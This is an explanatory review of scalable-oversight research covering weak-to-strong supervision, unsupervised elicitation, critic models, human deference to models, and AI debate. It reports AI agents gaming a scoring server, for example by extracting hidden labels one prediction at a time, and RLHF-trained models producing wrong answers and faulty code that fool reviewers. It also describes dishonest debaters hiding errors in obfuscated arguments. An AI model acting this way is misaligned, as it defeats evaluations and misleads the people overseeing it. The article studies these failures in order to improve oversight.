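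In one of the general-knowledge trials, a supervisor with one billion parameters scored 43.1% and labelled data for a model with 13 billion. The larger model scored 73.8% before this training, 74.7% after training on a random selection of weak labels, 80.9% after training on the filtered ones, and 81.2% after training on correct answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that training recovered 96% of the possible gain with filtering and 12% without it. They measure gain from the strong model's score before this training, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's score. The strong model's PGR was 0.81 before this training, 0.83 after training on the random selection and 0.99 after training on the filtered one. Filtering made a real difference in this trial, but a PGR close to 1 can come mostly from what the strong model could already do before training on weak labels.

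Filtering added less in mathematics. A supervisor that scored 4.3% on the test problems labelled training data for a model that scored 18.9%. The stronger model rose to 26.6% with filtered labels and to 26.0% with randomly chosen ones. The filter also became unreliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Picking the most accurate supervisor seems like an obvious alternative, but it can be a mistake. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split a supervisor's error into a part that the strong model can reproduce, and therefore inherits, and a part that it cannot fit, and therefore filters out. In the simplest case they study,

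strong model's error = A + inherited error

where A is the error that the strong model would make even with perfect labels, and all the errors are mean squares. Take a supervisor with an error of 5 and a strong model for which A is 2. If the model inherits 1 of the 5, its error is 3, which is better than the supervisor's. If it inherits 4, its error is 6, which is worse. Li and Cai construct two situations with these results, 3 and 6, although the supervisors' average error is 5 in both.

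They also prove that unlabelled data may not show which situation applies. In one example, two possible worlds look identical without correct labels, but training on a certain supervisor's labels raises the error by 1 in the first world and lowers it by 3 in the second. Any procedure for predicting whether the error will rise or fall without correct labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. A limited number of correct labels can resolve this, and the number needed to choose between supervisors does not grow with the size of the strong model's representation. The proofs cover models that train only a linear layer on top of fixed features, so they do not directly apply to a language model in which every layer is trained.

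All three papers require some known correct answers. Selective training and trust functions need them from a related task, and Li and Cai need some from the task itself. A supervisor who cannot judge most of the strong model's work may still have enough known answers, but they have to be representative. The chess result shows that a filter can quickly stop working when they are not.

Some newer methods train the strong model without a weaker supervisor's labels. *Allspark* (2026) describes one, W2S-OPD, that transfers what a small model learned in training. It measures how training changed the small model's predictions, adds that change to the large model's predictions, and trains the large model towards the sum. Weaknesses that the small model had both before and after training largely cancel out when the change is calculated.

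### Easy cases and no labels at all

If the labels for hard questions are unreliable, a developer can use easy-to-hard training, which trains the model only on easy questions that people can label correctly. For example, the haulage owner could mark payslips for ordinary daytime weeks and hope that the model will apply the same standard to complicated weeks. The risk is then that what the model learns from these sound labels won't carry over to hard questions.

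Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels from outside the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have the model label a set of examples itself and then search for the set of labels that fits together best. They score a set of labels D by

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The weight α balances the two. Without I(D), the search could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

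The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it usually rejects the change, and it does so more often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the finished set of labels. They assume that labels which predict one another well must reflect a single concept, and that this concept will be the one the task is about.

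A model trained this way scored 90.9% on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for one trained on correct labels. On judging solutions to school mathematics problems, the scores were 77.0% and 78.1%. On judging which of two chat answers was more helpful and harmless, a model trained this way scored 68.0%, and one trained on human labels scored 65.5%. The researchers also built a reward model for Claude Sonnet 4 without human labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code. The comparison depends on how reliable these scores are, since they came from a reward model for Claude Opus 4.

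One control experiment suggests that random mistakes are not always harmless. The researchers made a second set of labels that was as accurate as the elicited labels but had its errors scattered at random. When they put each set into the model's prompt as examples, the labels with random errors produced clearly worse results. They suspect that the elicited labels worked better because they matched the model's own understanding of the task.

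The method cannot find a concept that the model has no reason to consider. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. It may also find the wrong concept. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier unsupervised technique, looks for a pattern in the activations that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features, not just truth, can meet this requirement. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised techniques of this kind found whichever feature was most prominent.

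In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of unsupervised and easy-to-hard techniques under three conditions that are common in practice but rare in benchmarks. No technique was reliable under any of them.

The researchers first added a distracting feature to mathematics problems. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers think agreement did more damage because it is more prominent to the model. They then asked whether a set of political statements was factually accurate, but the answers from nearly all the methods matched the speaker's political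 leaning better than the facts.

Next, they trained on data in which almost every example was safe, as is normal for a developer who wants to catch rare misbehaviour. The task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, and the score was the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. An easy-to-hard classifier trained only on statements that one number is larger than another scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one, so the transfer from easy cases depended on the model.

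Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give confident verdicts on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the opinions, but every method was nearly as confident about the opinions. Combining several techniques, or adding easy labelled cases to an unsupervised method, helped in some cases but not reliably. They point out that developers would use these methods where they have no ground truth, so a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

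### Nine Claude agents work on the problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in April 2026, describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic had AI agents search for better methods. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the main task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

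Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. The agents devised methods, ran experiments, and exchanged findings and code. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000. In a run without separate starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human result.

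Several of the agents' methods combine ideas that people had already tried separately. One, with a PGR of 0.93, uses contrast-consistent search to produce a second label for each example and gives little weight to examples where this label differs from the weak one. It then adjusts the strong model to give confident judgments that don't change when the two chat answers are swapped. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example and uses Bayes' rule to combine the weak label with the strong model's own preference. It trains the strong model on the result, re-estimates the supervisor's reliability and repeats the process. A third, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best match how the strong model groups similar examples.

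Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether the gains depended on the chat data by applying two of the best methods to other tasks, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied on the strong model's judgments before training, which were much poorer for code.

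In a trial at commercial scale, the researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement of 0.5 points was within the range of chance. The researchers suspect that asking Sonnet 4 for a one-letter choice between two answers was too crude a way to elicit its preferences. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as the one based on Bayes' rule, which had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would perform on a large model.

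Some agents gamed the scoring. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs against tests, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was right. Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, and they report that limiting the number of submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was extremely strict.

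Even if no agent cheated, unlimited feedback makes the 0.97 less reliable, because agents that try hundreds of variants against the same test will keep some that succeed by luck. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, and the 0.94 suggests that at least one method generalizes. But the agents also relied on a score calculated from the ground truth, and a developer who wanted them to improve supervision on tasks that nobody can judge could not give them one.

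### Does corrected behaviour carry over?

A supervisor can label only some of the situations that a model will encounter, so the model must generalize what it learns to the rest. This is especially important for its conduct, because the situations that worry developers most, such as an agent having a chance to deceive its operators unobserved, are hard to include in training.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found both successes and failures of this kind in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. In one experiment, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misconduct in a set of fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero, although it had practised giving advice rather than acting. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants the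 model to act and why. Training on cases that resembled the test also raised the test score, but it did not improve results in separate audits of the model's behaviour.

A developer who saw only the test results would have thought all of these approaches worked. PGR can mislead in the same way when the test questions come from the same source as the training questions. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment shows that wide transfer is possible, but developers cannot yet assume it will happen.

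### When the model learns to predict its supervisor

The main objection to weak-to-strong experiments is imitation saliency, the concern that a model pretrained on human writing will easily learn to predict a human supervisor's errors. Those errors are often systematic because people share misconceptions. Such a model may learn to predict what a human rater would approve as easily as it learns what is correct, and predicting approval fits human labels better. In the payroll example, a model that learned the truth matched 80% of the labels, while one that learned to predict the supervisor matched all of them.

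Burns and colleagues found that larger strong models agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This is mildly encouraging, but the models had no training in imitating their supervisors, so it does not answer this objection. In another of their experiments, a network that had learned from unlabeled images still recovered about 40–60% of the gap when supervised by AlexNet, an old image classifier. This answers the separate worry about pretraining leakage. AlexNet's mistakes were no easier for the network to predict than a small language model's would be.

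Another reply is to drop human labels wherever people are unreliable. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this by asking models which of two blog posts a man had written, a task where models far outperform people. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test examples and 54% on the training examples. Putting their labels in the prompt left much of the model's ability unused, while unsupervised elicitation, which uses no human labels, reached 80% accuracy, about the same as with correct labels.

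Unsupervised methods might not find the truth in general, because they tend to pick out the most prominent concept. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that could be more prominent to a model than the truth. In their mathematics test, one character's approval of a solution misled most methods. A model that has learned to predict people could produce perfectly consistent labels that describe what people believe rather than what is true.

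A more practical reply is to check for imitation directly by asking the model questions on which the truth and the usual human answer differ. If the model gives the human answer, it is predicting its supervisor. Li and Cai's results suggest that a modest number of correct labels can be enough for such a check, at least in simple models, but the check covers only subjects where somebody has discovered that the usual answer is wrong. Researchers could also test the objection without waiting for a superhuman model. They could first train a strong model to imitate its weak supervisor, until it predicts the supervisor's mistakes as easily as current models predict ours, and then measure how much of the gap it still recovers.

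## Critic models that help people find errors

Critic models are meant to improve the supervisor's judgments, whereas weak-to-strong supervision leaves those judgments as they are and relies on the strong model to do better than the labels it is trained on. A critic receives a task and an answer and writes objections, usually by quoting part of the answer and explaining what is wrong with it. A person, or in some designs a weaker model, then considers the objections and decides whether to accept the answer.

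The method relies on errors being easier to recognise than to find. The haulage owner cannot read the payroll program. But if a critic reports that the program drops the hours after midnight on the last day of a month, the owner can enter one such shift and look at the payslip. A report that the program stores dates in an unsafe format would not help the owner, because checking it means reading the code.

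### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique summaries that answer a question about a passage, such as where a story is set. The model learned to imitate critiques that people had written of model-written summaries. It also learned to write summaries and to predict whether a summary had a flaw and whether a critique was helpful.

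The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. When people also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, they found about 50% more flaws and criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, up from 54%.

Reviewers might have accepted invalid objections from the critic, so the researchers also had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. The people who planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the critic helped reviewers find more real flaws with little loss of accuracy.

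Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were also harder to criticise. People found nothing wrong with fewer than 15% of the summaries from the weakest models and more than 30% of those from the best. When each model criticised its own summaries, the improvement in criticism outweighed the added difficulty. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental. They did not know whether it would hold if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning.

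A critic also has to describe the flaw it finds. The researchers compared how well models could tell that a summary was flawed with how well they could point out the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as models grew. A model might therefore recognize that a payslip is wrong without pointing to an error the owner can check.

### Training on planted bugs

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to critique code. For most of the training data, a contractor took a program written by ChatGPT, inserted a subtle bug and described it as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. The same contractor then rated several critiques of the altered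 program, noting which ones mentioned the bug and which raised false or trivial points. These ratings were the human feedback for RLHF.

Planting a bug gives the rater a known error to check critiques against. With an unaltered program, the rater may not know whether an obscure objection is correct or whether the critic has missed something serious. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse. The researchers suspect this was because raters disagreed more about critiques of those programs.

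For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed programs themselves. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per program. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and some did not know the relevant software libraries. The best programmers might have done better.

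A critic that raises more points catches more bugs but also invents more. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques for each program and selected the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and makes two objections, while another scores 1.5 and makes four. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher, but with λ = 0.5 they are 3.0 and 3.5, so the longer one does. The best setting depends on how harmful a missed bug is compared with a wasted check, and the researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data.

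Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer false or trivial points than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided contractors. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own.

The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read the critique judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. In a separate trial without critiques, a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison overstates how much reading a critique helps, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, though flagging answers that deserve a second look is itself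 useful.

### Critics in everyday code review

AI agents now write code faster than people can review it thoroughly. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated review as one of several checks on code that can't be assumed correct. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that OpenAI's reviewer examined every pull request (a proposed change to a shared program) inside the company and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer worked much better with access to the whole code base than with only the changed lines. The earlier CriticGPT experiments used short, isolated programs. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the system reviewed over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and OpenAI's own programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

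Results for other systems vary widely. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers accepted 36.4% of the reviews from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI code reviewer, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. They mostly rejected suggestions because they were invalid or did not fit the project's coding practices. Acceptance had risen steadily since the product's release. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers resolved about 30–40% of AI-written comments, whereas those at the appliance maker Beko resolved 73.8%.

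These figures do not all measure the same thing. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing a fault. A developer can close a discussion without fixing anything. Acceptance rates also leave out bugs that both the critic and the developer missed. McAleese and colleagues could count such bugs because they had planted them. OpenAI's reviewer may share blind spots with the model that writes the code, since both are the same Codex model.

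Asking a model for objections can itself cause false alarms. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict. The rate rose to 14.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and to 16.0% when it asked for a fix as well. The reviewers accepted about 1% of faulty programs with or without these extra requests. Many of the rejected programs that had been counted as correct were in fact defective, so the true rates of false rejection are probably lower. A further comparison found a similar proportional increase, from 3.7% for a bare verdict to 5.9% for the longest prompt.

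When most programs are correct, even a modest false-rejection rate can make most rejections wrong. Suppose that 50 programs in 1,000 are faulty and the reviewer catches nearly all of them. At a false-rejection rate of 10.6%, it also rejects about 101 correct programs, so only about a third of its rejections are justified. At 16.0%, it rejects 152 correct programs, and about a quarter of its rejections are justified. A developer who gets that many false alarms may stop reading the rejections carefully.

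### Correcting the model or following it

A person can also make the opposite mistake and accept whatever the model suggests. The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that people could do better than accepting every suggestion. It had no separate critic, so participants questioned the assistant themselves.

| Share of correct answers | Specialist exams | Long stories, five minutes |
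|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

Some participants said they cross-examined the model by asking for individual facts before its answer, or by presenting each option as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up. Participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on the exams and from 38% to 75% on the stories, but they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible.

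*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the conversations and found a different explanation for part of the gain. On the exam questions, participants took an average of 4.5 turns when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they did not. They did best when they didn't consult the model at all. The paper suggests that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The reanalysis found no such pattern for the stories, where participants could not have known the answers in advance. The evidence is indirect, since harder questions may simply lead to longer conversations.

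A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain on the exams. Each question had four options. A person who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4, so the unaided score of 57.2% corresponds to a k of about 0.43. If the person leaves the other questions to a model that gets 57.2% of them right, the combined score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

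The measured score was 75%. The calculation assumes that the model does as well on the questions the person cannot answer as on the rest, which is too optimistic if some questions are hard for both. With this strategy, people catch an error only if they already know the right answer. As the capability gap widens, k, the share of questions the person can answer, approaches zero and the person ends up approving everything.

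Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. The longer version of the paper, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), describes a preliminary trial with 192 people. They answered 55% of two-option questions correctly before consulting a model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options, a very short form of debate. This group was more accurate than the other half when the model was wrong, but did not improve significantly more overall.

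In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated their initial confidence, read GPT-4's answer and did about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right 75% of the time. Half of them also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

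The group with this guidance scored 73% and the group without it 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. Experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so better guidance might have helped more.

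Another ten people did the research without AI help and also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but their results suggest that the questions were not too hard for a careful non-expert. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple methods they tested, and note that expert judges or stronger methods might be less prone to this bias.

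### Measuring correction

Overall accuracy does not reveal whether people correct a model. Let m be the share of questions that the model gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person changes to wrong ones. On questions with two options,

accuracy = m(1 − s) + (1 − m)c

Suppose a model is right a fraction m of the time, and a person checking its answers corrects a fraction c of its errors but spoils a fraction s of its right answers. The person is more accurate than someone who accepts every answer only if (1 − m)c is greater than ms. If the model is right 75% of the time, c has to be more than three times s, so someone who corrects 40% of its errors but spoils 15% of its right answers scores 74%, just below the model. If the model is right 95% of the time, c has to be more than 19 times s. A study therefore needs to report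 c and s separately and compare the person's accuracy with that of accepting every answer. Correcting 40% of errors may still be worthwhile where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

Estimating c requires many wrong answers from the model. Some researchers get them by having the model argue for a wrong answer half the time. But people then have little reason to trust it, so the experiment no longer tests whether a good track record makes them defer. Recording people's judgments before they see the model's answer, as Recchia and colleagues did, shows which way the answer shifted those judgments. Participants also need to start without knowing the answer, or the study measures what they already knew.

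Studies should record whether people who reject a wrong answer have found the actual flaw. The *FindTheFlaws* data sets by Recchia and colleagues make this possible. Researchers testing critic models also need to count how often people accept a false objection from the critic.

### Answers trained to convince people

Unlike the model in the deference experiments, a model trained with RLHF changes in response to the people judging it, and it may learn which errors they miss. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two seven-billion-parameter models. People judged the models' work before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer to a question about a long passage and ten minutes for each program.

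| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people's approval of the model's outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The arguments for wrong answers contained fewer contradictions, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the reviewers wrote. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

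These numbers may be unreliable because Chandna and colleagues reported bugs in the training. When they fixed the bugs and reran one of the three setups, the effect did not appear. The other two setups have not been retested with the bugs fixed. If they are right about the bugs, the table shows how a faulty reward can produce answers that mislead reviewers, but not that ordinary RLHF does so.

Training critics on human ratings creates the same incentive, because an objection that sounds right can get a high rating. Planted bugs limit this, since the rater knows about at least one real fault, but they don't help the rater judge the critic's other objections. If a developer then trains the answering model on critic-assisted judgments, the remaining errors will tend to be those that both the person and the critic miss. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic's consistent biases could make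 the training worse. They wanted to compare models trained on feedback from people with and without a critic, but that was too expensive, so they measured only whether the critic helped people find more bugs.

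## Two models arguing before a weaker judge

A critic's objection can be as misleading as the answer it attacks, and a judge who needs the critic's help may not be able to tell. Debate lets the model that gave the answer reply. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two equally capable models to compete in a game. Each model answers the same question, and their answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's errors. After training, the developer can use a model's answers without holding a debate.

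The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, telling the truth is the best strategy against an able opponent.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with counting primes. There are 18 primes up to 64, but suppose Alice claims there are 19. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test all 64 numbers. Alice therefore has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Bob points out a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in turn.

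| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 = 3 × 17, and Alice loses. Reaching a single number took six splits, and a range of a million numbers would take only 20. If Alice had given the correct count, 18, at the start, Bob would have had no false count to dispute.

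Debates in ordinary language could narrow in the same way. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice has written a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the calculation step by step, and Bob disputes only one step, which calls a function from an outside library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company's computers run a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the computers run, which the haulage owner could do without reading any code.

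### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues also proved that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when both models argue optimally. A judge works in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes counting primes and working out who wins a game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

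The power comes from adding turns. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If Alice can present evidence, the judge can also decide questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether some assignment makes a 3-SAT formula true. If Alice answers that no assignment works, Bob can prove Alice wrong by producing one that does. Longer debates cover still harder questions. Alice can win if

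∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Alice has an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₂), she has a further statement x₃, and so on, until the judge H accepts her answer to the question q.

The theorem assumes that both models have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always identify which half of Alice's claim is false. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistake at the last step and that training finds optimal play. Irving and colleagues therefore treat it as an analogy and list ways real debates could fail. People may reject a true statement because it contradicts what they already believe. They may lose track of a long exchange even if they could check each step. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, but a debate follows only one line of argument. And if Alice is much more capable than Bob, Alice may be able to tell lies that Bob can't refute.

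The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small network that saw only six pixels of each image, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player did not have to name a digit in advance, so committing to a claim early made lying harder. But the players knew more than the judge only because they saw the whole image, not because they reasoned better.

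### Errors that neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Factoring provides a simple example. Quick tests can show that a number with several hundred digits is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that one of these non-prime numbers is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. If he guesses, he will almost certainly pick a range that contains no factor, and the judge will find that Alice was right about it.

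Barnes and Christiano do not think this exact trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge why a primality test is more trustworthy than a search for factors. In their physics debates, Bob had no such explanation to offer. To defend a wrong answer, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the argument contains several false claims, but the honest debater may not know which ones they are.

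The judge cannot reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. In one honest argument about physics, writing out less than half of the steps took around 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who doubts it but cannot point to an error.

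The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem only because its debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. The argument must therefore either be short or fail only if many of its steps are wrong. They think many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

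### Estimating where the error might be

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol in which the honest side can win with limited computation. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that people can judge, so they lose the advantage of examining only a small part of it.

In the newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and does not have to find the error. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the next topic, and in the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

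Suppose that Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and that neither model knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. In the last round, Alice's reward for saying "too low" is the truth value of the chosen subclaim (1 if true, 0 if false) minus Bob's estimate. On average this comes to

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

Saying "too high" also earns nothing on average. Alice can profit only by knowing something that Bob's estimates leave out. For example, if all ten subclaims were true and Alice knew it, saying "too low" would earn her 0.1 every time. The full protocol also rewards Alice in earlier rounds for spotting inconsistencies between Bob's successive estimates, and it raises the stakes each round.

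Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. First, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a counter-strategy that needs only moderately more computation and stops Alice from gaining by giving wrong answers, even if Alice's arguments are obfuscated. Second, an honest Alice that knows the truth of every subclaim can win against any Bob, provided that the argument is stable.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's truth value has at most a probability ε of changing, the conclusion's has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. Overturning a random quarter of the favourable studies removes the majority. Each favourable study then has a 1/4 chance of changing, while the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion requires all ten of its subclaims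 to be true, falsifying one at random overturns it. Each subclaim has only a 1/10 chance of changing, so ρ is 10. Bob can exploit this by rejecting the conclusion while being wrong by only 0.1 about each subclaim, for which the penalty is very small.

Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With d levels of subclaims, the number needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρᵈ. Over three levels, ρᵈ is 64 for arguments like the drug example and 1,000 for those in which all ten subclaims must hold. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. Mathematical proofs are a poor fit because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep the new protocol for fuzzier ones.

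The first published version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers fixed in July 2026 by correcting the definition of stability. The corrected theorem shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The proof constructs this strategy using a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because it needs the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. The guarantees are also averages over many questions, and Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split.

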